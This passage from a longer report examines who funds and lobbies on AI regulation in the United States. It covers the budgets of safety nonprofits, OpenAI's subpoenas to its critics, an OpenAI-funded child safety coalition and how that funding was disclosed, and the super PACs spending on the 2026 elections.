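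Public Citizen is itself an advocacy nonprofit, and its report ends by urging Congress to regulate AI and reject blanket preemption of state laws. That is no reason to doubt the counts, which anyone can check against the filings. Its claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation is much weaker, because the number of lobbyists doesn't show what they achieved.

Groups that work on AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less on lobbying, according to Truthout. By comparison, Microsoft spent $10.1 million and Lockheed Martin $15.7 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2025. Some nonprofits, however, spend more than some AI companies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that lobbies on biased algorithms among many other subjects, reported $1.8 million, compared with $1.2 million for Scale AI and $1.4 million for Shield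 AI, which makes military drones.

### Six groups compared

In the table, "not public" means that a group lawfully withholds its donors' names. A dash means only that the published summaries omit the information, and a reader would have to check the group's LD-2s, tax return or website for it.

| Group | Legal form | Latest revenue | Federal lobbying | Known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | – | $50,000 in Q2 2025; $90,000 to an outside firm from Q3 2025 to Q1 2026 | Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies (main source in 2023); full list not public |
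| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | $3.58 million (2024) | About $310,000 in 2025, unconfirmed; 2026 – | Not public |
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) | $45.4 million (2025) | – | Lightcone Foundation, more than 99 percent of 2025 revenue |
| ControlAI | Nonprofit; US tax category – | – | Outside lobbyists in the 2023–24 Congress; amounts – | – |
| Secure AI Project | Nonprofit; US tax category – | – | – | Not public |
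| Public Citizen | A 501(c)(4) with a sister 501(c)(3) | – | – | Says it takes no corporate or government money |

**Encode** shows how small these groups can be. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, and it had three full-time employees in 2025, according to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. It reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of that year, using Method A (U.S. Senate, 2025). Anthropic reported $920,000 for the same quarter, about 18 times as much.

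Encode's report is more specific than many companies' reports. It names two lobbyists, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, and lists the parts of each bill they worked on. These included a military research programme on the reliability of AI and a provision of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have overridden state AI laws.

Encode appears in more than one entry in the register. It registered to lobby for itself from March 2025. The U.S. Senate also lists it as a client of the firm THEGROUP DC from that September, and the firm reported $90,000 in fees over three quarters, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, a page that summarises the filings. A second Congress.wiki page for Encode covers another firm, HillNorth, which hadn't yet reported any fees. Adding the outside firms' fees to any expense totals that Encode reported for the same quarters would count them twice.

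The **Center for AI Safety Action Fund** is larger. Its revenue rose from about $719,000 in 2023 to $3.58 million in 2024, according to Siviq. It had only four employees in 2024 but paid $501,237 in lobbying fees and almost as much to lawyers. Some of the lobbying money probably paid for work in California, because the group also reported on its return that it co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of frontier models. Federal lobbying reports filed under Method A would leave that work out.

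The best available figure for the Action Fund's federal lobbying in 2025 may be too high. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts it at $420,000, made up of $310,000 in-house and $110,000 through the law firm Michael Best. The site's automated check marked the claim "unverifiable". If the $310,000 comes from the Action Fund's own expense reports, it already includes the law firm's fees, so the site counted them twice. The total would then be $310,000, about a tenth of the $3.1 million that Anthropic spent that year.

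Siviq's copy of the Action Fund's tax return has the names of large donors and the amounts they gave blanked out, but it does contain some evidence about control. In 2024 the board had two voting members, only one of them independent. The Action Fund also answered "no" to the question of whether it was related to any other organisation, although it shares a name with the charity it works alongside. "Related" has a narrow meaning on this form, based mainly on who can appoint the board, so paired organisations won't always show up as related.

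The **Future of Life Institute** (FLI), a charity, is much larger than the other AI groups. It took in $45.4 million in 2025 and spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, according to its *Financial Statements*. These figures don't show how much it spent on lobbying. If FLI has elected the 501(h) formula, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, or about 2 percent of its budget.

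Nearly all of FLI's income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board, so this is more like a transfer between related organisations than a gift from an outside donor. The statements don't show who gave the money to Lightcone. If Lightcone files as a private foundation, its return will name its contributors.

FLI didn't have to publish Lightcone's name on its US tax return (Form 990) because it counts as a public charity rather than a private foundation, even though nearly all its money comes from one source. It qualifies under a category for organisations that support other charities. Lightcone's name is public because auditors list transactions with related organisations and the audited accounts are on the German parliament's lobby register. The accounts were available within months of the end of the year, much sooner than most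 Form 990s.

**ControlAI**, a British-founded group, campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This aim isn't apparent from its early American lobbying. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists three bills, all from the 2023–24 Congress and all about deepfakes or the unauthorised use of people's likenesses. Both lobbyists named had worked for members of Congress.

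Some nonprofits outside the table have lobbying teams as well connected as those of AI companies. The AI Policy Network, which registered in April 2025 according to the U.S. Senate, named seven lobbyists in its *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026, as many as Anthropic had in-house. All seven had worked in Congress, and two, Chris Stewart and Drew Ferguson, had been Republican members of the House. They lobbied on topics ranging from chip exports to "uncontrolled superintelligence" and reported contacts only with the House and the Senate.

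The groups in this field also overlap. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024 and joined Encode the same year. In the register, the contact for Encode and the contact in the Action Fund's U.S. Senate entry have different names but the same telephone number. Most likely, one law firm handles the paperwork for both. A shared adviser is weak evidence of a shared strategy, just as two companies with the same lobbying firm aren't necessarily allies.

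### Encode and the Secure AI Project in the states

Federal records don't cover some of these groups' most active campaigns. In early January 2026, Encode and the Secure AI Project, within days of each other, hired the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, to lobby in Nebraska, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). By mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 between them, not counting staff time. That is about as much as Encode reported for federal lobbying in one quarter of 2025.

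Both groups supported Nebraska's Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which a Republican legislator introduced on 15 January. The bill would require companies that operate AI chatbots to write safety plans, set up a formal system for reducing risks and publish the results. The two groups backed similar bills in Utah and Tennessee, where they had also registered lobbyists before Republican legislators introduced the bills.

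The Examiner presents this sequence as a pattern. It shows that the groups were involved early, but not that they were the reason for the bills. Organisations normally hire lobbyists before a bill is introduced, whether they want a new law or have heard a bill is coming and want to shape it. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that much of the interest comes from elected officials who approach it.

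In January 2026, Encode donated $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah. A few days later, Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill that Encode supported. The timing doesn't prove that the money influenced him, since groups usually donate to politicians who already agree with them. But it is reasonable to ask whether it did, as it would be if a company gave money to a legislator days before he introduced a bill it wanted.

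The campaigns also tried to win over the public. In Utah, Encode paid for a poll that found broad support for the bill, then did grassroots lobbying by citing the results in mass text messages that urged voters to press their representatives to back it. In Tennessee, the two organisations run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which has made heavy use of another commissioned poll.

The name "Tennesseans for AI Safety" could draw accusations that the group is a front, because its sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are based in Washington and San Francisco. The accusation would be fair if the group hid its sponsors. If its website and messages name them plainly, the name is only local branding, which companies and their trade associations also use. The Examiner found the sponsors' link to the group through public records but doesn't report how the group describes itself to Tennesseans.

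### Who pays, and why critics object

The Examiner mainly objects that left-leaning donors and activists are behind a campaign for regulation in Republican states. Revanur said in 2023 that most of Encode's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder and a liberal donor. More recent tax filings show that grantmakers linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors still support Encode. Some of its staff have worked for Democratic politicians or left-leaning groups.

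Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with lawmakers of both parties. Its public record partly supports this. It has promoted both Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and it gave Fiefia, another Republican, $10,000. But even if a group is nonpartisan, donors can influence which issues it works on by choosing to fund it.

There is much less evidence about who funds the Secure AI Project because the group doesn't disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. The project's policy director worked there too. These ties make Coefficient Giving an obvious place to look for grants to the project, but they don't show that it is a donor.

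If Moskovitz does fund the project, it would raise the question of whether he stands to gain commercially, because Anthropic named him as an investor when it raised money in 2021. As with Anthropic's own support for regulation, the rules might help or hurt his investment, and his financial interests might have no bearing on his philanthropy. The same question and caveats apply to any donor with AI shares, whether the group they support wants more regulation or less.

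Relying on a few funders is a problem even when they have no commercial interest. FLI would lose almost all its income if Lightcone stopped giving, while a trade association with hundreds of dues-paying members can annoy one of them without risking most of its income. But few people will pay dues to a group that works on the risks of a new technology, so groups like these may have to depend on rich donors at first.

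Critics also argue that safety plans would burden developers, and the two sides repeat their arguments from the federal fight over preemption. Who funds a group does not determine whether its arguments are sound, but it helps a legislator judge how far to trust a poll or draft bill the group supplies.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit to try to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing the company over its plan to give its for-profit business more independence from the nonprofit that controlled it. One of OpenAI's critics, the nonprofit Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill to make large AI developers more transparent and protect whistleblowers.

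OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to Encode and to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, who received his at home in Oklahoma. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company also targeted CANI, a group that opposed the restructuring, and several other small organisations.

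Calvin's subpoena contained nine requests, which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *OpenAI #15*. Several were about Musk, including whether he had helped set up Encode, given it money or coordinated with it. Some of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and FLI, which Musk had helped fund in its early years. The fifth request was for documents identifying everyone who had ever given Encode money, with the amount and date of each gift.

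Two other requests also went beyond Musk. One covered all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance, and the other covered all its documents about SB 53. Johnston's subpoena also asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources and its documents about the restructuring, but it didn't mention SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them" and that their backers might own shares in OpenAI's competitors. Kwon described subpoenas as a routine step for anyone who joins a lawsuit, and said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate.

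Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode, spoken to its staff or had anything to do with SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while the bill was still before the legislature. Encode's lawyers objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered. Kwon, however, said that the lawyers on both sides had civil exchanges, and that Encode's side denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest.

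Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had asked only that. He said the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought the company had good reason to be wary of Musk but wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

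OpenAI had reason to ask whether a competitor was secretly paying for a campaign against it, since lawmakers and the court would have wanted to know. But the SB 53 request is hard to reconcile with Kwon's explanation, because it covered everything Encode had on a bill that would regulate OpenAI, with Musk's involvement as just one example. Kwon said OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to align it with other standards. Calvin said the company had asked the governor to exempt any developer that does evaluation work with the federal government, which would have gutted the bill.

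At least one of OpenAI's suspicions had an innocent explanation. The chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI took the name as a possible link to Musk, who runs Tesla. According to The Decoder, the owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

By both sides' accounts, the courts didn't settle whether Encode had to name its donors. Kwon said the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence for the Musk case more generally, but that isn't a ruling on the subpoena to Encode. thezvi, who is strongly critical of OpenAI, argued in what he called an amateur legal analysis that the demand for all funding sources violated the right to associate in private. He cited the *Bonta*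 decision on charities' donor lists, but that case was about a state's blanket demand, and a court might treat a subpoena in a single lawsuit differently.

Documents released since then support the groups more than they support OpenAI. The tax filings that the Washington Examiner described in April 2026 link Encode's money to Omidyar and Democratic donors, not to Musk or Meta. Encode still hasn't published a full list of donors, so there could be others. Publishing the list would have answered O'Leary's question without a subpoena, but the law didn't require it, and Encode's donors may have had reasons to want privacy.

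## Company campaigns run through trade associations and coalitions

Companies often campaign, legally, through trade associations and coalitions. Some of these bodies publish a list of members, while for others, outsiders have to find the sponsor in a state filing. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed its critics to find out whether a competitor was paying for their campaigns. In 2026, several child safety groups wanted to know who was paying for a coalition they had joined, which turned out to be OpenAI.

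### Why companies campaign through other bodies

Companies campaign through trade associations and coalitions partly to share costs. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and other gig companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that spared them from giving drivers full employment benefits, according to CalMatters (2026). They could split the bill because they all stood to gain. Members of trade associations share costs continuously by paying dues.

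Coalitions can also give a company credibility. A company that asks for rules on its own product has an obvious interest, so support from parents or charities counts for more than its own. OpenAI, for example, teamed up with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

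Companies may also want to keep their names off a campaign, because some people will reject a proposal once they know who is paying for it. This motive is the most likely of these to lead to poor disclosure, because a company can share costs or borrow credibility while being named openly.

### Trade associations and coalitions that name their members

The Data Center Coalition is a trade association for companies that build and use data centres, and its members include OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies disagreed about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, but both need electricity and buildings. Membership is therefore good evidence that a company cares about data centres, but readers can infer little from it about the company's other views.

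Searching the federal lobbying register for OpenAI won't turn up lobbying by a trade association that OpenAI belongs to. The association files under its own name and has to list OpenAI only if the company meets the test for affiliated organisations.

The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025, campaigns on the same subject. "Coalition" has no fixed legal meaning. It can be an incorporated body with a board and staff, a project inside a lobbying firm, or just a name. A coalition can announce only its best-known backers, so readers should check whether its list includes everyone who pays. Any federal lobbying reports for the AI Infrastructure Coalition would be under its own name, as the association's are.

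OpenAI has been open about joining other groups that work on child safety. In *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*, the institute, a nonprofit that brings together companies, officials and charities, announced that OpenAI had joined and quoted the company's head of youth wellbeing. Anyone who later reads the institute's advice on chatbots can find out that OpenAI is a member.

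### The fight over chatbot rules in California

Two bills on children and chatbots reached California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2025. Common Sense Media co-sponsored the stricter one, and lobbyists for OpenAI and tech industry groups opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that October. He signed the other, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

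Common Sense Media then drafted a ballot measure with new bans, including one on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure, the AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which largely copied SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, so a voter who supported both might have ended up with the weaker one. CalMatters reported that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative, but the company did not hide its role, which a spokesperson confirmed to the Sacramento Bee in a story that ArcaMax republished.

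On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have made chatbot companies estimate users' ages, protect minors by default, submit to independent audits and stop advertising aimed at children. The merged measure dropped the ban on sexually explicit chatbots for minors and a ban on phones in schools. In the announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure, and it welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the campaign.

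Representatives of eight child safety and technology groups objected to the measure in a letter to legislators on 4 February (Bennett, Haworth et al., 2026). Their main concern was liability. The measure covered only "severe harms", defined as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or violence, which excluded mental distress. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of $1,000 per violation or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. The measure also appeared to rule out class actions, under any law, over AI harm to children.

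That last provision, a bar on class actions, could have been valuable to OpenAI. At least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group. Under the bar, families could still sue individually, but large numbers of them could not sue together. Some of the other objections are weaker. For example, the joint announcement lists ChatGPT as something the measure would regulate, although Bennett and colleagues thought it might fall under an exemption for systems businesses use solely for commercial purposes.

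John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the groups it usually worked with, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He added that once voters approved the rules, the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change them. Common Sense Media did not answer the specific objections but said the measure would be the country's strongest law on AI safety for young people.

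Common Sense Media met the opponents in February, and the partners put the measure on hold while they looked for a deal in the legislature. In March EPIC and other groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely.

### What the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition disclosed

The campaign's committee was called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On 1 April the San Francisco Standard reported that child safety groups had joined it without knowing that OpenAI was its only funder. Three other articles retell the Standard's findings, so they don't independently confirm them. They are Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* and Zukas's *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (2026). Zukas gives the most detail, but he writes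 for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks.

California's own records are firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) gives the committee's official name, which begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", and lists the owners of the company that gave the money. Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who had accused the company's critics of dodging questions about their own funding, signed the form on 22 January.

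The form lists $61 billion, which appears to be the value of the parent company's stake in OpenAI OpCo, the subsidiary that paid, and not a contribution. It also names Microsoft as a member of the parent company, but that doesn't mean Microsoft chose to fund the campaign.

The amount is in *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a list from the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign finance regulator. It shows $10 million from OpenAI OpCo and no other contributor. The list leaves out anyone who gave $10,000 or less, so there could have been small donors, but they can't have mattered much. The entry is under the title of OpenAI's original December measure, probably because the partners filed their joint text as an amendment to it. A search of the page for "Parents & Kids" would therefore have found nothing.

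The table sets these records beside the Standard's findings as Zukas retells them.

| When (2026) | Where | What it disclosed about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint press release | OpenAI supports the measure; nothing about money |
| 22 January | State form signed by O'Leary | OpenAI sponsors the committee |
| February | Emails to child safety groups | The text says "sponsored by Common Sense"; OpenAI is in the fine print of an attached flyer |
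| March | Emails asking groups to endorse principles on child safety | Nothing |
| 17 March | The coalition's website at its launch | Nothing, on the home page or the membership page |
| While the measure was pending | State list of top contributors | OpenAI gave $10 million |

OpenAI's funding was therefore not strictly secret. From late January, anyone who looked up the committee in the state's records could have found the company's name. But a small charity is unlikely to search campaign finance records before it answers an email about child safety, and the emails became less informative as the campaign went on. The law required the fine print on the February flyer. That fine print disappeared when the campaign turned from the ballot measure to a list of principles, which suggests that the organisers disclosed the sponsor only where they thought they had to.

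Two of the 14 organisations on the coalition's list at its launch left after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard didn't name, called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join once he found out. According to Wilkins, he objected to OpenAI setting the rules for its own dealings with children. Most of the 14 had not left by then, and some may have known about OpenAI's role from the start.

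Three OpenAI lawyers set up the committee on 8 January, the day before the company announced its deal with Common Sense Media. Yet NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That wording makes the coalition sound like an existing group that OpenAI came to support.

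### Was it a front group?

Wilkins calls the coalition a front group, and Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that its website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". Astroturfing is campaigning that imitates spontaneous public support. A critic who calls the coalition a front group has to show funding, direction and concealment.

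The evidence on who funded the coalition is very strong. The evidence on who directed it is good but incomplete. OpenAI's lawyers created the committee, but nobody has published its internal rules or shown who approved the emails. The coalition met its disclosure obligations in the state's records but did badly at disclosure in the places where potential allies would look. "Front group" seems a fair description of how the coalition presented itself in March, but a poor one of the January campaign, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media had announced together.

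The headline of Wilkins' article describes OpenAI as secretly funding the nonprofits' work, but the reporting shows only that OpenAI funded the coalition that asked the nonprofits for endorsements.

Gizmodo and Zukas also point to a possible commercial motive. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs World, which sells an age verification product. But the measure might not have sent World much business, because OpenAI already had a system for predicting users' ages and, as Bennett and colleagues complained, the measure would have let AI developers use their own age checks. OpenAI would have gained more directly from the limits on lawsuits.

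### OpenAI's statement on advocacy

OpenAI did not reply when Gizmodo asked about the coalition. On 1 June it published a general statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), mainly to answer questions about its president's donations to the super PAC Leading the Future. The company said groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent, and not use tactics like astroturfing", and promised to make its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

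The coalition's website and March emails did not meet that standard. The statement does not mention the coalition, so it is unclear whether OpenAI thinks the website and emails met the standard or regards the episode as a mistake.

OpenAI also said that it hadn't donated to "political candidates or campaigns". That is consistent with the state's records if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns. But the regulator lists a $10 million contribution from OpenAI to a campaign to pass a ballot measure, which most people would call a political campaign. The statement would probably lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that OpenAI had made no such contribution.

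By August OpenAI was openly associating itself with the effort. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, endorsed SB 1119, which requires age checks and independent audits, and said the bill built on measures OpenAI had supported, including through its work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In September Newsom signed a package of online safety bills for children that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reported that the company had negotiated over the new chatbot law, named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT.

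### Meta and the Digital Childhood Alliance

Meta, like OpenAI, has a reported link to a child safety campaign. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that wants app stores to verify users' ages and get parents' consent before children download apps. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so they would have to do most of that work, and Meta, whose apps include Instagram, could rely on their checks.

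The commercial gain is easier to see than in OpenAI's case, because the policy moves the cost of checking ages from Meta, the reported funder, to its competitors. But the evidence of funding is weaker. California's rules for ballot measure campaigns put OpenAI's name and contribution on the public record, while the report about Meta relied on people familiar with the arrangement. Most nonprofits that lobby for a bill don't have to name their donors, so the public may never learn how much Meta gave. The reported funding also doesn't show that Meta chose the alliance's policy. Parents' groups could want app stores to check ages for their own reasons, and might have asked Meta for money because it agreed with them.

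### The case for company-funded coalitions

A company and a charity can want the same law for different reasons, and working together is often the quickest way to get it passed. Common Sense Media had campaigned for chatbot rules long before OpenAI agreed to any, and its founder, Jim Steyer, told KQED that he would use whatever strategy got protections for children into law. Many parents wouldn't have minded if OpenAI's money had helped pass rules they wanted. Even the Standard described the coalition's principles as fairly uncontroversial, though vague.

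Funding doesn't prove control, since a charity with many donors can refuse a condition that one of them attaches. This defence is weaker for a group that gets nearly all its money from one company, and weaker still if the company's lawyers set it up. It also doesn't excuse leaving the sponsor's name out of an email, because even people who share a company's aims should be able to decide whether to work with it.

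To judge whether each group is an open partnership or a front, a few facts would be most useful. For the OpenAI coalition, they are who hired its public affairs firms, who approved the March emails, and whether members could vote down a position that OpenAI wanted. For the Digital Childhood Alliance, they are what share of its budget comes from Meta and whether its member groups knew about the money. A record of opposing the sponsor on something that mattered to the sponsor would count strongly in either group's favour.

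Coalitions that campaign against technology companies should answer the same questions about their funding. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants laws to protect children from AI, planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. A list of its member groups wouldn't show who is supplying that money or whether any of those donors would profit from the laws it wants.

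## Election spending by AI companies and advocacy groups

The Alliance for a Better Future launched as a campaign to protect children from AI and later spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Gage describes it as a pro-AI group, although its original target was Big Tech. Election records can't show which description is right, but they show much more about money than lobbying reports do, because super PACs have to name their donors.

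### How election money becomes public

Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the name of every donor who gives more than $200 in a year and, for individuals, their employer. They must also report any money they pass to other committees and what they spend for or against each candidate.

Donors' names usually come out later than the spending. A super PAC must report a large advertising purchase within a day or two, but it names donors only in its regular reports. In October, a super PAC called Building the Future, which favours data centres, spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Its latest report listed no donations (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026), so it had presumably raised the money after the report's cut-off date of 30 September. Reports on the last weeks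 before the 3 November election weren't due until 3 December.

Nonprofits can keep their donors private, so when a social welfare organisation gives to a super PAC, the FEC record lists only the organisation.

### One gift, from donor to advertisement

The table follows a gift to Leading the Future, the super PAC that supports the AI industry.

| Step | Public record |
|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, give $25 million to Leading the Future | Leading the Future's FEC reports, under the couple's names |
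| Leading the Future sends money to American Mission, its super PAC for Republican races ($20 million by autumn 2026) | Both committees' FEC reports |
| American Mission runs an ad promoting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" | Google's archive of political ads, and American Mission's FEC reports |
| Contractors make and place the ads | FEC reports name the company that the super PAC paid, but not always the companies that did the work |

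Leading the Future pools its donations, so nobody can tell whether the Brockmans or another donor paid for this ad. At least $10 million of the $20 million can't have paid for it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that this money reached American Mission between April and June, and the ad aired before the March primary.

Leading the Future's spending can be traced only as far as its contractors. The super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept.

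The ad didn't explicitly mention AI, only Gober's support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democratic races, praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The super PACs that want more regulation also ran pro-Trump and anti-Trump ads for different voters, and the article's examples from both sides don't mention AI.

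Money from Public First Action, the social welfare organisation on the other side, is harder to follow. In the second quarter of 2026, its super PAC for Democratic races, Jobs and Democracy, received about $3.3 million from Public First, another of the group's super PACs, which names its donors. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Jobs and Democracy also received nearly $10 million from Public First Action itself, and the records don't show who gave that money. Jobs and Democracy spent heavily that quarter on Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, so a reader can trace Amodei's gift to the Bores race about as well as the Brockmans' gift to Gober's.

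### The two main networks

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future | Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit arm, 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
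| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Main aim | One national set of AI rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no override of state laws without a comprehensive federal law |

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its backers modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which supports friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against critics.

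The two networks' positions on regulation partly overlap. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that he would accept federal preemption of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal approach.

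Leading the Future's biggest donors give to a super PAC, which has to name them, and the super PAC funds the nonprofit Build American AI. In the Public First network, the nonprofit Public First Action collects the money first and passes some of it to its super PACs. As a result, the public knows far more about who funds Leading the Future than about who funds Public First.

Build American AI can still spend money with little public disclosure. *The Influence Machine*, citing WIRED, reports that in April 2026 a marketing agency working from a Build American AI brief offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. The campaign didn't disclose its funding to viewers. Videos that don't mention a candidate generally don't have to appear in FEC reports either.

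Carson, a former Democratic member of the House, founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican member who has also lobbied for the AI Policy Network. Carson says that employees of OpenAI, Google and other AI companies have given to the group. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million that the group said it had raised by June, so as much as $60 million came from donors whom it doesn't name. Molly White's election tracker on her site Citation Needed describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. That description doesn't match the total the group reported, though it may be accurate for the money that the public can trace.

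Some newer groups also spent against the industry's candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million by October between its super PAC and its nonprofit, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, announced $4 million in spending.

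### Meta's committees

Meta funds super PACs directly as a company. These super PACs were ready to spend $65 million during the 2026 elections, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and some of them aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). An anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), found that Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million up to 22 June. Google and Meta also back another super PAC together.

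Committees that spend on state candidates generally report to state regulators, so a total based on FEC data can leave out much of what Meta's committees spent.

### Totals raised and spent

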